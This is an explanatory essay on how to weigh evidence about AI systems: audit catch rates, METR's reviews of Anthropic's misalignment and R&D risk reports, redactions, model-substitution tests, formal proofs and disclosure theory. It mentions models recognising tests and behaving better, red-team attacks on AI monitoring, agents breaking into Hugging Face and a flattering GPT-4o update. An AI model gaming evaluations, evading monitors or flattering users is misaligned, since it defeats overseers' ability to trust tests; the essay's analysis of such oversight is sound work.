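Some philosophers think the demand to see inside a system is often misplaced. Alex London, of Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors regularly and rightly rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London thinks patients would suffer if doctors chose an AI system that was easier to explain but less accurate.

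The history of medicine offers a good deal of support for his view. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, because they had a theory about how the disease spread. They learned the theory was wrong only when trials measured the results and showed that less drastic operations kept women alive just as long.

A correct explanation of a model can similarly mislead. Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to list unexpected relationships that the unflawed stroke models had learned, then looked for them in patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held in those patients, compared with 6% of relationships chosen at random, so a doctor who understood the models perfectly would have learned many false things about strokes.

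In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a more general position, which they call computational reliabilism. They argue that when a computer simulation has too many steps for a person to follow, a scientist may still believe its result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Scientists can establish this by checking that the program carries out the intended calculation, comparing its results with the world, seeing whether different assumptions lead to the same result, looking at the record of similar simulations, and drawing on expert judgment.

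This is a convincing account of what the user of a system needs. You can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works. But an auditor needs more than black-box access, because somebody has to read the program to check that it carries out the intended calculation. The record of past simulations is also useful only if it includes the failures. The sub-postmasters' problem was that they couldn't get Fujitsu's log of known errors, which was a record of this kind. Durán and Formanek show that a user can do without an explanation, provided that someone else has seen enough to establish that the system is reliable.

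Demonstrated accuracy is enough on its own when the test cases resemble the cases that matter, the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and there are enough cases to reveal the kind of mistake you fear. A trial of aspirin can meet all three conditions. The tablets do not change when a researcher is watching, and thousands of patients can report whether their headaches went away. Volkswagen's laboratory results failed the second condition because the cars behaved differently during tests than on the road. A model that might cause a disaster once in ten million uses fails the third, because nobody will run enough tests.

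A source's accuracy also has to apply to the decision you are going to make. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model produced rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. The rule would have improved the model's score in a test on past patients, but a hospital that followed it and sent asthma patients home might have killed them. The researchers decided not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern and they could not read it to check.

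London could reply that nobody had demonstrated the accuracy that mattered. The models had predicted deaths under the usual care, but the hospitals wanted to know what would happen under different care, which a trial could have tested. This is correct, but a trial would have revealed the mistake only through patients' deaths, whereas the researchers found it by reading a rule. They might also have found it in the neural network from outside, by entering the same imaginary patient with and without asthma, much as GPT-6 Astra did with the stroke models. But someone would have had to think of testing asthma, and finding such a mistake depends less on luck when the model is readable.

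A record of accuracy is least helpful when the dispute is about a single case. A hospital that buys a stroke model mainly wants to know how it performs over thousands of patients. But a sub-postmaster on trial for theft needs to know whether the software made a mistake in her branch that week, and she cannot learn that from its error rate, even if the rate is very low.

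## Reading what an audit report establishes

Your surveyor has now been inside the cracked house, and she reports that she found no evidence of sinking foundations. Perhaps she dug beside the walls and saw that they rest on firm ground. Or perhaps she walked through the rooms for twenty minutes and noticed nothing. To find out how much her sentence is worth, you can ask these questions about her report, or about any other audit:

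1. What claim did the auditor test? "The foundations are sound" promises more than "I saw no new cracks".
2. On which version? The seller may have knocked down a wall since her visit.
3. Over what period? A crack that opens in dry summers may be closed in March.
4. With what evidence? She may have measured the walls herself or read the seller's measurements.
5. What did anyone withhold, from her or from you?
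6. How likely was she to find a fault if there was one?

The chance of finding a fault matters most when the report is clean, and the other answers help you estimate it.

### The arithmetic of a clean report

Suppose one house in five has a serious flaw, and surveyors wrongly report a flaw in 5% of sound houses. Of 1,000 houses, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. If surveyors catch 60% of the flaws, they pass 80 flawed houses and 760 sound ones. So 80 of the 840 clean reports are wrong, and a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 10%. If surveyors catch only 10% of the flaws, they pass 180 flawed houses, and a clean report, which may be worded identically, lowers the chance only to 180 in 940, or about 19%.

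In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw before the audit, *c* the share of flaws the audit catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

*chance of a flaw after a clean report = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]*

| Share of flaws the audit catches | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 75% |
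| 90% | 3% | 82% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 83% |

An audit that catches 5% of flaws and raises false alarms 5% of the time provides no evidence either way. If it catches 10% with the same false alarm rate, a clean report is still nearly worthless, but an alarm deserves attention. For the chance of a flaw to be below 1% after a clean report, the audit has to catch more than 96% of flaws.

A second clean audit, by a team that also catches 60% of flaws, would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 4%, provided the two teams miss flaws independently. If the second team uses the same methods and misses the same flaws, the chance stays at 10%.

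Auditors can estimate their catch rate by looking for faults that someone else has planted. When Sheshadri and colleagues hid unwanted behaviours in AI models, their investigating agent found 35.5% of them by chatting and 58% with its best tool. You can't put those figures directly into the formula. The agent had to make ten guesses about every model, so it never issued a clean report, and nobody measured its false alarms.

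Another method is to attack a safeguard and see whether it holds. In March 2026, a METR staff member finished three weeks of attacks on part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's monitoring that also found new vulnerabilities. These exercises show that a monitoring log with no alerts is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems, though they don't produce a percentage.

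Evaluators and companies can also agree about the risk while disagreeing about the catch rate, which is the share of flaws that a test catches. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests were. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which lowers the catch rate.

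### Levels of assurance

Accountants have standard wording for how thoroughly they checked. Under international standards, an auditor who gives *reasonable assurance* gathers enough evidence to keep the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, for example by confirming balances with the bank and counting stock in the warehouse. The auditor then states a positive opinion, such as that the accounts are fair in all material respects. "Material" means big enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. A company's yearly audit gives this level of assurance.

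An accountant who gives *limited assurance* does much less, mostly asking managers questions and looking for figures that seem out of line. The accountant then reports that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Many companies get this kind of review for their half-year results. Your surveyor's "no evidence of sinking foundations" sounds more like limited assurance, though she may have checked more than that wording suggests.

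Neither term comes with a number, but auditors often plan their work with a simple formula:

*risk of an undetected error = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. If these are 40%, 50% and 25%, multiplying them gives a 5% chance, before the auditor reports, that an error will arise and go undetected. Once the auditor has issued a clean report, the chance of an error is slightly higher, at about 6% if the false-alarm rate is again 5%, because the companies that received alarms, including some without errors, are no longer counted.

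Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and examines the whole organisation. The auditor can rule out that the company has deceived the auditor about something important only at the fourth level.

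They consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all developers of advanced AI. The leading companies should soon reach level 2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so a reader of any AI audit today has to assume that the company did not set out to fool the auditor. METR wrote in 2025 that its review practices would not be robust against a developer who tried to game them.

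The scale should stop people from treating a week of tests and a year-long investigation as equivalent. But a level describes the auditor's access and effort, not how likely the audit is to catch a problem, which the formula for a clean report depends on. An auditor with full access to a company might still not know how to recognise a dangerous model.

### Two METR reports on Anthropic

METR published two reports in the autumn of 2026 that look similar from a distance, since each is an outside judgment on Anthropic. They rest on very different evidence:

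| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What did METR examine? | Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims | How much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and how much of the increase is due to AI |
| Which models? | Those Anthropic had by 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2 | Released and unreleased models, up to October |
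| With what evidence? | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal benchmark scores, training data and staff interviews |
| What could Anthropic block? | Any part of the review, or all of it | Any non-public information |
| What did it remove? | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### October: agreement without adequate evidence

In its 186-page August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods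 would detect a higher risk.

These findings are compatible because METR based its agreement mainly on the models' limited abilities. A surveyor who can't rule out that a garden shed is sinking may still call it safe because it is too light to hurt anyone. Her reason would no longer apply if you built two more floors on top. In the same way, METR's agreement gives little support to a claim that a much more capable Anthropic model would be safe.

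It also does not show that the July models had the aims Anthropic intended. If a misaligned model would probably have produced much the same results in the company's tests, the good results have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and are weak evidence of alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

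METR's agreement also doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's test results, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They could find gaps in the argument, much as Goldman's second expert can raise objections after hearing the first one's reasons, but they could not tell from the report whether Anthropic had recorded the results correctly.

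METR read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is useful for an auditor to disclose because readers who can't see the examples still know to lower their estimate of the monitoring.

An earlier review shows even more clearly that an auditor can agree with a conclusion while finding some of the evidence for it weak. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the survey had been the only evidence. It agreed because of other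 evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR published two versions of that review because Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. The original criticisms may seem unfounded to someone reading them alongside the revised report, so readers need to know which version of the report a review covers, as well as which version of the model.

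Anthropic could have vetoed the October review altogether. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because readers would never see a review that a company had blocked. But Anthropic let METR publish some severe criticism, so it evidently did not use the veto to suppress everything unwelcome.

### November: a conclusion without most of its evidence

In November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing AI "twice as quickly as last year". This summary omits that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure. It also omits the uncertainty, since METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier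 rate.

The public can check part of the case. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. According to Bot Mutiny, the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

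The benchmark evidence alone is therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's choice of "about twice" within that range rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the hidden evidence were a single unambiguous number, because readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

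METR's claim about the cause of the acceleration deserves less confidence than its claim about the speed. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and called that guess substantially uncertain. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Research overall may speed up less, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic also redacted its analysis of such bottlenecks, because that analysis bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

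The private version of the August risk report shows how much a true statement can leave out. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. A member of the public could easily have thought the factor was 1.3.

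The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What redaction does to a reader's conclusions

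When a company removes evidence from an audit report but leaves the auditor's conclusion unchanged, the conclusion still reflects everything the auditor saw, but readers lose the ability to check it. Brinsa quotes METR as saying readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

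An audit report may mislead if the company can remove findings as well as evidence. Suppose 20 of the report's 100 passages are damaging. The company removes all 20, along with 32 of the 80 harmless ones because they contain trade secrets. A reader who sees 52 black bars should give each one a 38% chance of hiding something damaging, compared with 20% for a passage picked at random. A reader who doesn't know that anything is missing sees 48 harmless passages and concludes that the company is doing well.

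A list of redactions prevents that second mistake, and a good one also lets a reader work out which conclusions depend on the hidden evidence. METR's November assessment, for example, includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions. A legislator or a second auditor can also use such a list to ask for a particular item, which is easier than asking for everything. (Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.) If the evidence becomes public later, people can check whether METR described it fairly.

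A list of redactions sometimes shows that they hardly matter. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions. A reader who trusts him on that point can treat the published evaluation as nearly complete.

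The auditor can also examine the redactions themselves. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the report with and without redactions and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. Not every audit includes this check. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, did not assess whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate.

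A table has limits too. METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, and a label such as "training data" doesn't tell you whether the evidence was strong. METR did not publish the prompts or code from its investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but Cotra tells careful readers of that report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Readers of the November assessment are at a greater disadvantage because they can't see the redacted material.

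### Whether the audited system is the one in use

An audit of the July models covers only those models. Anthropic's risk report appeared in August and METR's review of it in October. By then, METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, for Anthropic. Someone who read the review the week it came out and then opened a chat with Claude may well have been talking to a model the review did not cover.

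A provider can change a system without renaming it, by retraining the model, compressing it to save money, or rewriting the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more flattering. Users complained, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. Safeguards can also differ from their description. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Before that disclosure, an auditor who relied on the company's description of those safeguards would have been wrong about what was running.

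A model's test score can change a great deal when its ability has hardly changed, so the change is easy to misread. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime, and all of them were. It got 98% right in March and 2% in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was much good at the task.

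In model substitution, a customer pays for one model and gets another, usually a cheaper one. The customer can only send text and read the text that comes back. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical check for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). The check gives the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. With about ten answers per prompt, it typically had a 77% chance of catching the alterations they tried. They checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

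A difference like this does not prove fraud, since the provider may have compressed the model or changed a setting. The method also needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for models such as Claude or GPT. The customer can instead record how a service behaves on the day of the audit and watch for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) asks the model for one word and records the probabilities it assigns to the possible choices. This check is cheap enough to run continuously and can detect a single step of further training. However, many services hide those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them, using prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers. Even a slight change to the model then shifts how often it gives each one. Such prompts were easy to find for models that answer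 immediately, but the result does not extend to models that reason at length first.

Unofficial resellers commonly seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that claim to provide access to leading models, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. It examined three of the services more closely, and about 46% of the identity checks on their models failed. Some of those papers may therefore describe models that their authors never tested.

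A provider that expects to be checked can make substitution much harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues found that tests based on text alone work poorly when the substitute is a compressed version of the same model, or when the provider swaps only some of the requests. If it swaps one request in twenty, and you have a prompt that always exposes the substitute, the rule of three gives about 60 queries for a 95% chance of catching it. Real prompts don't always expose the substitute, so you would need many more. A provider that recognised your test prompts could also send those to the genuine model, just as Volkswagen's software turned on the full emission controls during laboratory tests.

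Cai and colleagues also consider secure hardware that can certify which program it is running. If the auditor records a digital fingerprint of the weights, the hardware could confirm that the service is using those weights. The certificate would also need to cover hidden instructions and safety filters, because changing these can change the answers even when the weights stay the same.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, for example that the company has not retrained the model, and that the finding lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change quickly, and occasional in-depth reviews would cover those that change slowly, such as management. This seems right, provided that someone other than the company decides when an assumption has failed.

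### Whether audits become rituals

Some critics think that more auditing would make matters worse. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing had spread through British public life, and called much of it "rituals of verification". An auditor often can't judge the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so she checks whether the organisation has a system for managing quality. The organisation then learns to produce the records that auditors want. This reassures people, even though nobody has examined the teaching or care itself.

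The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that targets and paperwork were distracting doctors, teachers and police officers from their real work, and that officials chose performance indicators because they were easy to measure. She doubted that any of this restored trust. C. Thi Nguyen argues in "Transparency Is Surveillance" (2022) that experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't follow. If experts must justify every decision to the public, they may invent simpler reasons or do only what they can easily defend. For example, a charity that donors judge by its low office costs might lay off the people who check whether its programmes work.

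AI companies could easily produce rituals of this kind. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Cotra says it is hard to tell whether companies have merely trained their models to do well on the published tests of good behaviour. A developer could pass such an audit every year and still know little about what its models would do in an emergency.

An audit is a ritual, in Power's sense, if it gives the same verdict whether or not there is a fault. You can expose one by planting faults and counting how many the auditors find. The best response to this problem comes from Gujarat, where pollution audits were rituals until Duflo and colleagues changed the system to include re-checks that measured the smoke directly.

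Nguyen's argument applies more to public justification than to audits by other experts, since a METR researcher can follow reasons that a newspaper reader can't. O'Neill still supported accountability, through people with enough time and experience to make an informed, independent judgment of the work and report it in terms others could understand. For AI, this favours letting auditors choose their own tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, over giving them a fixed list that companies can prepare for.

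Planting faults can't fully answer the objection, because it doesn't measure how much other work the audit displaces. Nurses on a ward might catch every error the auditors plant in its records because they spend an hour a day on forms, but nobody would count the infections they could have noticed in that hour.

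## What to believe when the system cannot be examined

The seller of the cracked house may refuse to let any surveyor in. Another house may exist only as an architect's drawings, and the owner of a third may have knocked it down last month. Nobody can inspect any of these houses, but each case leaves you with different evidence.

If the owner of a system won't let you examine it, you can still talk to the owner and to others who have had access, and consider why the owner is refusing. If the system hasn't been built yet, nobody is hiding its faults, because it has none yet, and your best evidence is how the designer's earlier systems turned out. If the system no longer exists, images and maintenance records may survive, but you can't run new tests to answer a question that nobody asked at the time.

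Outsiders may be unable to examine an AI model because the company keeps it secret, either to protect its business or to keep the model from criminals. The company may also not have released the model yet, or not have built it, or it may have withdrawn the model after something went wrong. Companies often keep a copy of a model they withdraw, so someone could still decide to let others examine it.

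### Checking the answer instead of the source

In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged another Italian mathematician, Niccolò Tartaglia, to a contest. Fior set thirty problems that all came down to cubic equations, which hardly anyone could solve at the time. Tartaglia solved them and kept his method secret for years. Anyone could check his answers without seeing the method or trusting him, by putting each number back into its equation and seeing whether the two sides matched.

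You can also check a proof without knowing whether it came from a professor, an AI system or someone dishonest, but long proofs are hard to check. Expert referees may spend years on one and still miss a mistake. Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, makes the checking mechanical. The author has to spell out the argument in full, and a small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

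On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean. The computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed the conjecture in 2002. Imagine a network of points that you have to colour. Each link between two points has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it quickly by choosing a colour for one point, following the rules outwards, and trying another colour if they clash. But suppose you know only that the best colouring obeys either at least 99% of the rules or at most 1%. Khot conjectured that, if there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell which, and that this remains so however close the two figures are to 100% and zero. (A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.)

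Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A reader of the Lean version doesn't need to know how OpenAI trained the model or how often it is wrong, though an unfamiliar argument from a source that often makes mistakes would normally deserve a good deal of suspicion. Even if the model wrote a thousand bad proofs first, they don't count against the one that passed, whereas leaving out the failures would make a forecaster's track record worthless.

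You still have to trust the kernel, the program that checks the proof. It could contain a bug, or the computer running it could malfunction. However, the kernel is small enough for experts to read closely, and a sceptic can run the same proof through several other checkers written for Lean. Someone should also check the axioms, which are the statements a proof assumes. Lean lets authors add their own axioms, so an author could simply assume the conclusion, but this is easy to catch because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

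It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that Lean proofs are still very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that checking this often takes human experts. For example, you can show that a problem is NP-hard by finding a fast way to convert other hard problems into it. If the formal definition left out the word "fast", the conversion could take a million years to solve the original problem and then write down a network that matches the answer. The "conjecture" would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Experts therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but these are far shorter than the proof.

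Some answers that aren't proofs are also easy to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found in July with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that the researchers could send the code to anyone, who could then see whether it recovered the secret keys of a weaker version of HAWK. The other attack was on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. It is harder to check because it only speeds up earlier attacks, and an attack that is faster but still too slow to finish gives no recovered key to look at.

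Most of what people want to know about an AI system cannot be checked by formal proof. Nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a theorem. A company could prove that its software multiplies numbers correctly and still not know whether the model gives safe advice about mushrooms. A checked proof is also little evidence that the source's other answers are reliable, since a system that proved the Unique Games Conjecture might still be very bad at identifying a death cap mushroom.

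### When the method is secret

Sometimes an answer would be easy to check, but publishing it would be dangerous. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, but they have not told the public which algorithms are affected, how the attacks work or exactly when they found them.

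The secrecy is reasonable, since a published attack could help criminals before everyone had switched to something safer. But a company that had found very little could give the same excuse, so outsiders have to judge the claim by other evidence.

The companies' separate discoveries are some evidence, because two teams of experts are unlikely to both imagine a weakness in well-studied mathematics. But the public learned of both discoveries from one statement, which the companies wrote together. The statement also leaves open whether they found the same weakness. If they did, each discovery confirms the other, but if they found different ones, each rests on one company's word. And both companies sell AI models, so even if they made their discoveries independently, both may have a motive to exaggerate what their models can do.

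Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doesn't have that motive. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its confirmation adds a great deal if its own mathematicians then checked the work, much as a second expert adds evidence by testing the first one's reasons, but little if it relied on an American summary. The news was also useful to Whitehouse, because he wants organisations to stop treating the agency's deadlines for new encryption as optional. But he played down the danger, saying that there was no immediate threat and that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

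Costly action can also be evidence. If the seller of the cracked house offers to pay for any foundation repairs over the next ten years, that is stronger evidence than his word that the foundations are sound, because the offer is cheap only if he is right. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist both these weaknesses and future quantum computers. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. If the weaknesses were imaginary, the companies would gain nothing by rushing such a large engineering project.

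This evidence is weaker than the seller's guarantee. The companies had to make the move sooner or later, so the only extra burden is moving quickly, and so far they have mostly just announced the move. But outsiders will be able to check part of it. Anyone who knows where to look can see which encryption method a browser and a website are using, so in July 2027 you could find out whether the companies' public websites have switched.

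Britain's unchanged timetable is also informative. The NCSC still asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. An agency that expected today's encryption to fail next year would probably have asked them to move sooner, unless it thought they couldn't.

Anthropic's record also gives some reason to trust it. Anyone could test the July attack on HAWK, and according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026), the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Anthropic noted that neither July attack affected any system in use, so it could safely publish both. You would expect an honest company to publish harmless findings and withhold dangerous ones.

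Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the weaknesses exist, but it is a much weaker guide to how serious they are. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he was briefed. Prince tells people to assume the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption. But Bloomingbit (December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA. Prince may only be recommending caution, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict, but a reader can't tell from either how much danger there is.

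Fortunately, most people don't need to know. The US National Security Agency, whose advisory Tsai also quotes, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. That was a good reason to switch before anyone found these weaknesses, and it still is even if they turn out to be minor.

The companies might be able to prove more without giving away their methods. If one of them can really forge digital signatures, a referee could create a new key and ask for a forgery, just as Fior tested Tartaglia with equations. This wouldn't work for an attack that is still too slow to finish. In that case the company could at least publish a digital fingerprint of its paper, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as a jumble of letters and then unscrambled it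 two years later. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the attack works, but it would later show that the company had not changed its story. (It would need a kind of fingerprint that the weaknesses don't affect.)

### What a refusal tells you

Often a developer shows outsiders nothing. According to a well-known argument in economics, you should then assume the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

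Suppose ten people are selling houses, and each has an honest survey that gives the house a different score from 1 to 10. The sellers can show the survey or hide it, but they can't forge it. If they all hide it, buyers will assume that each house has the average score, 5.5. The sellers with scores of 6 to 10 would do better to show their surveys. Once they have, buyers can work out that the remaining houses score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3. Now the sellers with a 4 or a 5 want to show theirs, which lowers the average of the rest to 2. The seller with a 3 shows the survey next, and then the seller with a 2. Only the worst house is left, so buyers can assume that any seller who hides the survey has a score of 1.

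The argument assumes that buyers know every seller has a survey. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some bad news can stay hidden if buyers don't know this. Suppose ten more sellers, whose houses also average 5.5, never had a survey and can't prove it. Sellers with bad surveys can now hide among them. If the sellers with scores of 1 to 4 say nothing, the houses of the fourteen silent sellers average about 4.6, only a little below the overall average of 5.5. The seller with a 4 is therefore better off hiding the survey, the seller with a 5 is better off showing it, and the process stops there.

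The argument also fails if disclosure has a cost. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some sources will then stay silent, even when everyone knows they have the information. For AI companies, Goyal and colleagues list the exposure of trade secrets and personal information among the risks of giving an auditor access. Even someone who can only send queries to a model may be able to copy its abilities, extract some of its training data or find a way around its safeguards. A company with a good model may therefore refuse an audit.

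You can use Bayes' rule to work out what a refusal means. Suppose you think 30 out of 100 developers have a bad system, and that 90% of those, or 27, would refuse an audit. If 40% of the 70 good developers would also refuse, that is another 28, and the chance that a developer who refuses has a bad system is 27 in 55, or 49%. If only 5% of the good developers would refuse, the chance is 89%.

| Share of good developers who would refuse | Chance of a bad system after a refusal | Chance of a bad system after consent |
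|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 4% |
| 20% | 66% | 5% |
| 40% | 49% | 7% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, good and bad developers refuse equally often, so you learn nothing from a refusal.

An auditor can make a refusal more informative by removing the honest reasons for it. She can offer to work on the company's premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and look only at what she needs. Fewer good developers would turn down that offer, so a refusal would be more suspicious. The company's record also helps. A company that has never let anyone examine a model may just be secretive, but one that allowed audits of its last four models and refuses one of the fifth gives you reason to wonder what has changed.

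Sometimes a developer refuses an audit because it doesn't know what the auditor would find. It is then like Dye's house seller who has no survey, but its ignorance is less reassuring because it built the system. If people readily excuse developers who have never tested their systems, developers may decide it is safer not to test them.

In practice, people seem to trust silence too much. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in "Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?" (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that the second player should treat silence as a 1. First players mostly reported high numbers and often withheld low ones, but second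 players who received no report guessed too high on average. The players who withheld numbers had a fairly accurate idea of what the second players would guess, so they had good reason to keep quiet.

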